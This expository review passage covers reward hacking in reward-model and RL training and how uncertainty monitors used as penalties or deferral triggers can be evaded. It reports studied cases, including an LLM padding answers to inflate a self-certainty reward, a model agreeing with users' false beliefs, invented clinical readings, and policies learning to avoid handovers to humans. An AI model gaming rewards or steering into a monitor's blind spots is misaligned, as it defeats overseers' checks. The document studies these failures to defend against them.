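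Bukharin and colleagues repair a reward model by pairing each successful attack with an ordinary response that R₁ scores above average, and marking the attack as rejected. They add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Adding many more pairs made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks resemble each other.

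Policies could then train for about three times as many steps before reward hacking set in (two to three times in the paper's more detailed results). In the synthetic setting, the policies' best quality rose only slightly, so the main gain was stability. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

### When disagreement tracks quality

Bukharin and colleagues also measured the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold model's quality ratings. It was −0.05 on ordinary responses, where disagreement barely predicted quality, and −0.70 on adversarial ones. They conclude that disagreement is useful for finding adversarial examples but that subtracting it from the reward during policy training mostly adds noise. Eisenstein and colleagues similarly found that subtracting the standard deviation rarely beat the plain average.

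Part of the −0.70 correlation reflects only R₂'s ability to recognize a bad response. The search keeps R₁ high and pushes R₂ down, so a large disagreement among its results largely means a low score from R₂. The −0.05 does not rule out a useful penalty either. A policy under training starts with ordinary responses and may drift towards extreme ones, so a penalty that is noise at first could become informative later.

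Adv-RM's negative examples also depend on the assumption that a response is bad if R₂ scores it very low. An optimizer that minimizes R₂ will also exploit errors in R₂, for example by finding good but unusual responses that R₂ underrates. The human verdicts suggest that this is uncommon, but about a fifth of the attacks on Nemotron-4 were not clearly worse than the ordinary response, and training on such pairs would teach a reward model to reject acceptable answers.

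### What a failed attack leaves behind

A search that rewards disagreement between the two models misses the errors they share. Suppose both overrate a very long answer and score it 3. With λ = 10, the attacker's reward for that answer is 3 − 10 × 3 = −27, so it learns to avoid such answers. Adversarial training then removes the errors that only R₁ makes, and the next policy can still exploit the shared ones. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It matters most when the two models differ only in the order of their training data, as in their synthetic test.

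The attack may have failed after two rounds because few individual errors remain, or because this attacker, which starts from one language model and uses one search method, can no longer reach errors that a different kind of attacker might find. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a "hacker" policy attacks a frozen reward model while an auditor learns to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal features. The auditor then suppresses the reward for suspicious responses during training. The auditor does not depend on a second reward model, but it cannot distinguish an exploit from a good response with the same features.

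Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that repaired reward models still have exploitable errors, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model as a clinical counsellor against a reward model built on psychologists' preferences, and listed 20 habits that the reward model appeared to encourage. They then built about 15,000 new preference pairs in which the rejected reply showed at least one of these habits, added them to the original set of roughly 30,000, and retrained the reward model. A policy trained against the new reward model also hacked it: its reward scores kept rising while its results on an external benchmark of counselling quality first improved and then declined. Most of its habits were different from the earlier ones.

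Accuracy on held-out preferences was 78.5 per cent for the old reward model and 78.6 per cent for the new one, so researchers could not have predicted the new hacking from it. *EvoRS* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should test reward models on the responses that policy training produces. The retraining may have contributed to the new hacking. Baldo and colleagues chose preferred replies from the quarter that the old reward model scored highest, so any exploit not yet on their list could have entered the data as a preferred reply.

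Dynalize leaves the reward model unchanged and adds penalties while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and describes at most one new bad habit that the reward model seems to reward. A smaller model checks every later response for each habit on the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5 points. At the end of training, the average benchmark score was 3.84 with Dynalize and 3.39 with the reward model alone. On creative writing, the scores were 60.8 and 56.0.

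These penalties change in the right direction, because they increase for whatever the policy does often. Their new information comes from the language model that writes them, so they will miss any habit that model also favours. The method also works only after a habit has appeared. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60 per cent. With Dynalize, it grew in the same way until a penalty covered it. This delay is acceptable for a verbal habit but not for an exploit that does serious harm the first time.

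### Paying for true labels

If the policy's outputs are labeled with their true quality, there is no need to assume they are bad, and it is safe to let their novelty fall. Such labels are easy to get for some tasks. For instance, *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) keeps retraining a reward model for intermediate reasoning steps on examples that agree with the final outcome. When there is no outcome to check against, the labels have to come from people or a better judge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward signals a model generates entirely for itself often fail.

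If labels are expensive, the choice of which outputs to label matters. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, compare labelling outputs of the untrained model with labelling outputs that training is likely to favour. In their idealized account, training against a judge's score j multiplies the probability of each output by exp(βj), up to a common factor. With β = 4, an output that the judge overrates by 1.5 becomes about 400 times as likely relative to the others, but a sample from the untrained model will seldom include it.

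The "envelope" method starts from the model that training against the current judge would produce and gives extra weight to that model's rarer outputs. If the true quality and the corrected judge both lie within a set distance of the current judge, the envelope has the best worst-case coverage of the models that training could produce. Nobody can normally verify that condition, and a judge with one very large error may violate it.

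They tested the method on clinical notes, with a judge that rewarded complete documentation and so overrated notes with invented vital signs. Only 1.6 per cent of the untrained model's notes contained three or more invented readings, so a sample of eight would include at least one such note about 12 per cent of the time. A language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes, and the note-writing model was then trained against the new judge. After training, the share of notes with three or more invented readings rose to 19.8 per cent when the labelled notes came from the untrained model, but was 1.0 per cent when they were envelope samples. A stronger language model supplied the labels and the final ratings, so the experiment does not show whether physicians would agree with them.

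The effect of sampling was easier to isolate in a second experiment. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimizing against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 per cent. The rate was still above 33 per cent after 256 labels on ordinary samples, but fell to 2.1 per cent after 256 labels on envelope samples. Each label corrected one answer to one question, and there were 116 such answers, so the labels could cover all of them, which is not possible for open-ended text.

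Dandapanthula and colleagues label outputs once, before the final training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, repeated the cycle of labelling and training four times with small models. In each round, a gold model labelled pairs of responses from the latest policy, and a new reward model trained on the labels. The first round's policy fell to negative gold scores once it was more than about 200 nats from its starting point. In later rounds, the policy's gold scores stayed positive even when the reward model trained only on the newest labels. Since training on only the newest labels used no more data than the first round, the gain came at least partly from labelling the latest policy's outputs. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better still.

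Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. The results also depended on where each round's policy started, and restarting from the original model was the most reliable. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though its reward model kept getting new labels. By then the policy's outputs had lost much of their variety, so later training had few alternatives to reinforce.

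## Using uncertainty only at run time, as a signal to defer

Developers can also leave the uncertainty score out of training and use it only to monitor the finished policy. When the score exceeds a threshold, the policy defers by handing control to a person or a simple fallback controller.

In the earlier example of 10,000 regions, the value estimate was too high in 100, and the uncertainty score flagged all but two of those. A policy trained without the penalty settles in any of the 100 overvalued regions, so a trigger based on the score catches it 98 per cent of the time. A policy trained on the penalized estimate settles in one of the two regions that the score misses, so the same trigger never fires. A score that has already served as a penalty may therefore be a poor signal to defer, because training has steered the policy away from the cases the score could have caught.

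### How far each use moves the policy

The KL divergence from the original policy roughly measures optimization pressure. For best-of-N, it is at most log N − (N − 1)/N. The derivation ranks every possible output from 0 to 1 by its score. A single draw is equally likely to have any rank q, while the best of N draws has density Nq^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winning draws gives the limit. The density never exceeds N, so no output can become more than N times as likely as before.

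| Use of the score | Divergence from the original policy |
|---|---|
| Hand over above a threshold | None |
| Redraw flagged outputs, if 20 per cent are flagged | 0.22 nats |
| Keep the best of 20 policies | At most 2.0 nats |
| Keep the best of 512 outputs | At most 5.2 nats |
| Train against the score | No fixed limit |

The best-of-N figures are upper limits and can be well above the actual divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large N is. But some of the policies that Wolf and colleagues trained against reward models moved more than 200 nats from their starting point, and best-of-N would need over 10⁸⁷ samples for its upper limit to reach that.

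Two papers used the same score, self-certainty, at different points on this scale. Self-certainty measures how far a language model's next-token predictions are from treating all tokens as equally likely. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) used it to choose among N answers, and it outperformed other confidence measures at large N. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) used it as the only reward for training on mathematics problems. When a fixed copy of the starting model computed the score, the policy learned after about 100 updates, or some 22,000 responses, to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised the score while accuracy collapsed. The exploit did not appear when the current policy computed the score. The papers also differ in other ways, but their results fit the idea that a score can be good enough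 for selection and still fail as a training reward.

### Failures that trigger nothing

An uncertainty score that is kept out of training can still miss unfamiliar scenes. Under feature collapse, such scenes get low scores however the policy was trained. A policy that uses the same features will also act as if the scenes were familiar, so its mistakes will tend to coincide with the score's. The 98 per cent figure in the example is based on the assumption that they don't.

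In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) built an alarm for robots whose policies had learned by imitating demonstrations, so no policy had trained against it. The alarm uses two scores. One comes from applying RND to the policy's image features, and the other measures how widely several action sequences sampled from the policy scatter. The alarm sounds only if both scores are high over a short period, because policies can cope with many unfamiliar scenes.

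Across five tasks, the alarm caught 91 per cent of failures, on average less than a third of the way through the time allowed. It also flagged 35 per cent of successful runs. The combination had a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.67 for RND alone, where 0.5 is chance. Römer and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms in familiar, successful runs, but they have no guarantee for missed failures because they calibrated the alarm only on successes. The limit also doesn't cover the type of threshold used for these results. With a type it does cover, the alarm caught 72 per cent of failures and flagged 16 per cent of successes.

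The inputs to the uncertainty score strongly affect how many unsafe states a filter detects. In a simulated driving task from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, the training data contained no visits to the danger zone. A safety filter that used only the density of the predicted state detected 56 per cent of unsafe states. Including the action raised this to 87 per cent, and using ensemble disagreement about the transition raised it to 95 per cent. The threshold mattered as much, since setting it 0.3 too high reduced detection with ensemble disagreement from 95 to 43 per cent.

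An agent can fail even when very little in the scene is unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies a video game in which the coin is always at the far right during training. When the coin is elsewhere, the agent ignores it. Only the coin's position has changed, so a novelty score could easily stay low.

### How optimization pressure returns

Deferring takes someone's time, so developers often subtract reward each time an agent does it. In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025), an agent receives 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a fixed amount for each request for help. When uncertainty triggers the request, this deduction can turn uncertainty back into a penalty.

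Suppose a robot can do a job in 50 ways. A learned reward model gives each of them 0.9, but each succeeds only 10 per cent of the time. The uncertainty score flags 49 of them, and when it flags a method, a person takes over and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. Training without this handover doesn't favour the one method that the score misses. If the robot chooses each method equally often and the handover is added after training, the job succeeds 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 93 per cent of the time.

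Suppose the trigger is active during training and each handover subtracts c from the reward. A flagged method then earns 0.95 − c, while the missed method earns 0.9. With c = 0.3, the flagged methods earn 0.65, so the policy learns to use the missed one. It never hands over, and the job succeeds 10 per cent of the time. With c below 0.05, the policy learns to use the flagged methods and hands over every time. If the reward reflected real outcomes, the missed method would earn 0.1, and the policy would learn to use it only if c exceeded 0.85. The handover penalty is therefore most dangerous when the reward estimate is also wrong. Forced termination inside a learned model creates a similar incentive to avoid flagged inputs.

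Developers have to guard against agents deferring too rarely or too often. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) trains agents to ask for help and needs an extra condition in the reward so that they don't learn to never ask. *UCPO* (2026) uses a reward that encourages a language model to express uncertainty when it rarely does so and discourages it when it does so too often. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, study agents that never meet the expert during training, so they cannot learn to avoid handovers.

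A policy may gain from avoiding interventions even when its reward doesn't penalize them. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a real robot arm to plug in a USB connector while a safety monitor could replace its actions with those of a recovery policy. The monitor intervened when either the predicted risk or the uncertainty of that prediction was too high. The task reward had no term for interventions, but they interrupt the task, so avoiding them can still increase reward. In the training run the paper plots, interventions became rarer over time.

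That decline could mean that the policy was becoming safer or that it was finding unsafe behaviour that the monitor missed. Counts of unsafe events help distinguish these explanations because they came from failure annotations, not from the monitor. Sessions averaged 15 such events, compared with 32 when the monitor used predicted risk alone. The final success rate was also higher, at 83 per cent compared with 66. The uncertainty score remained useful, but session totals don't show whether it missed more events towards the end.

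Selection can also happen after training. Suppose one training run in 20 produces a policy that works in a blind spot and never defers, while sound policies defer on 5 per cent of inputs. A developer who trains 20 policies and keeps the one that defers least will pick a blind-spot policy 64 per cent of the time. Common benchmarks reward similar choices. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checks it, and that checking can use up the allowed steps. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes this kind of evaluation as a form of selection among model releases.

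This may partly explain why language models so rarely decline to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 frontier models of the time that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and could abstain, but they almost never did. This tests whether the models abstain on their own, though, and a separate uncertainty score might have flagged the same questions.

Tuning the threshold on the policy's own behaviour can hide a problem too. Suppose developers regularly reset the threshold to the 95th percentile of scores in recent runs. If the policy starts spending a tenth of its time in an unfamiliar region, the threshold rises and much of that region stops triggering a handover. Adjusting the threshold once is a mild form of selection. For example, *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) chooses among four settings for a language-model agent's monitor using half of the tasks and tests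 its choice on the other half. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a paper on power grids, uses separate data to set its threshold so that the fallback covers a set fraction of the states in which the policy does much worse than a reference controller. This directly limits missed failures on those data, which calibration on successful runs can't do.

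### A novelty score used only as a diagnostic

In *ANCHOR*, Cho, Im and colleagues (2026) used a novelty score only to record where their policies went. They pretrained policies on recorded data, then trained them further in the environment without those data. Success often collapses at the start of this second stage. Their method, ANCHOR, limits the collapse with a gradually fading KL penalty that keeps the policy close to its pretrained version.

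The novelty score was the error of RND predictors trained on the recorded states and then frozen. A state counted as novel if its score was above the 95th percentile for recorded states, so about 5 per cent of familiar states would count. On a simulated kitchen task, 44 per cent of early states were novel with ANCHOR, compared with 77 per cent for a method that used a fading imitation penalty. The success rate fell by 0.03 with ANCHOR and by 0.58 with the other method. On a door-opening task, about 95 per cent of states were novel with either method, and success fell little because it was already low.

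No policy was trained against the novelty score, so ANCHOR's lower score is unlikely to come from learned evasion. A low score would have been much harder to interpret if novelty had been part of the objective. Cho and colleagues claim only that novelty and collapse are associated. They measured novelty over the first 30,000 steps and the kitchen collapse over the first 100,000, so they can't tell which came first.

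### One score in both roles

Some systems use the same score for training and at run time. Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025) came closest to testing this in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one policy with ten value networks and pessimistic value estimates, which discourage actions on which the networks disagree, and a second policy to imitate the data. At run time, the system subtracts a multiple of the networks' disagreement from the value of the first policy's action. If the result is lower than the value of the imitator's action, the imitator acts instead.

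| Dataset | Pessimistic policy | Imitation | Switching between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 75.5 | 92.6 | 94.7 |
| Walker2d, expert | 26.7 | 108.2 | 105.4 |
| Hopper, expert | 5.3 | 110.6 | 37.8 |
| AntMaze, medium play | 8.3 | 0 | 63.3 |

Disagreement was still informative after it had been used in training, especially in the maze, where neither policy did well alone. But on Hopper, deferring at every step would have scored 110.6, so the trigger left the pessimistic policy in control far too often. Neggatu and colleagues observed that the value networks became overconfident on such narrow data. Training against the disagreement may have made this worse, but testing this would require using the same trigger with a policy trained without pessimism. No published experiment appears to compare using the same score only as a penalty, only as a trigger, and as both. Deep-SPIBB,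 which uses uncertainty to limit how far training can change the policy, would be a useful fourth case.

A run-time system can also search for low uncertainty. In *Introspective Visuomotor Control* (2021), high uncertainty signals that a robot may be failing, and the robot recovers by moving to the position with the lowest uncertainty. This search is much smaller than policy training, but it also favours positions where the uncertainty estimate is wrongly low.

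### Why training may still need the score

A policy that ignores uncertainty during training may need help constantly at run time. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a walking robot's policy visited more uncertain states when it trained without an uncertainty penalty. In automated driving, *Centaur* (2025) found that handing over to a cautious fallback improved safety metrics but lowered the overall driving score. The score fell further as the monitor caught more failures, and the paper warns that this approach would rely too much on human intervention.

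The handover to a fallback policy can also come too late. If a running robot needs ten steps to stop but the uncertainty score rises only two steps before a ledge, even a perfect fallback can't prevent the fall. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* addresses this by learning a safety value for each state, equal to the smallest safety margin the robot would have from then on if it acted as safely as possible. The method treats high uncertainty as a failure, and the fallback takes over when the value gets too low.

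The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that had to pull a block from a stack. Failures fell from 41 per cent without a filter to 30 per cent with a filter that ignored uncertainty, and to 20 per cent with the full method. The fallback controlled about 38 per cent of the steps, and the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1 to 8 per cent. The main policy never trained against the uncertainty score, but the fallback did, so it could have learned to seek states where the score was wrongly low. Shithil and Liu avoided this by training their recovery policy on predicted risk alone and using uncertainty only to decide when to switch to it.

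Training with a safety filter active can have large benefits when the filter is reliable. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a policy trained without accounting for its filter may keep triggering it, and proves that training inside a suitable filter doesn't reduce the best safe performance a policy can achieve. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) penalized policies for the size of the filter's corrections. In real drone flights, violations of the safety limits fell from 48 per cent with standard training to 3 per cent with the largest penalty, and returns improved. That filter used a model of the drone's motion to predict unsafe actions. With a learned uncertainty score, the same penalty would act like the handover charge in the example and could push the policy towards situations where the score is wrongly low.

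Developers could train the policy against one uncertainty score and use a different one to decide when to defer. But two scores learned from the same data are likely to underestimate uncertainty in some of the same places, and training will already have moved the policy towards those places.
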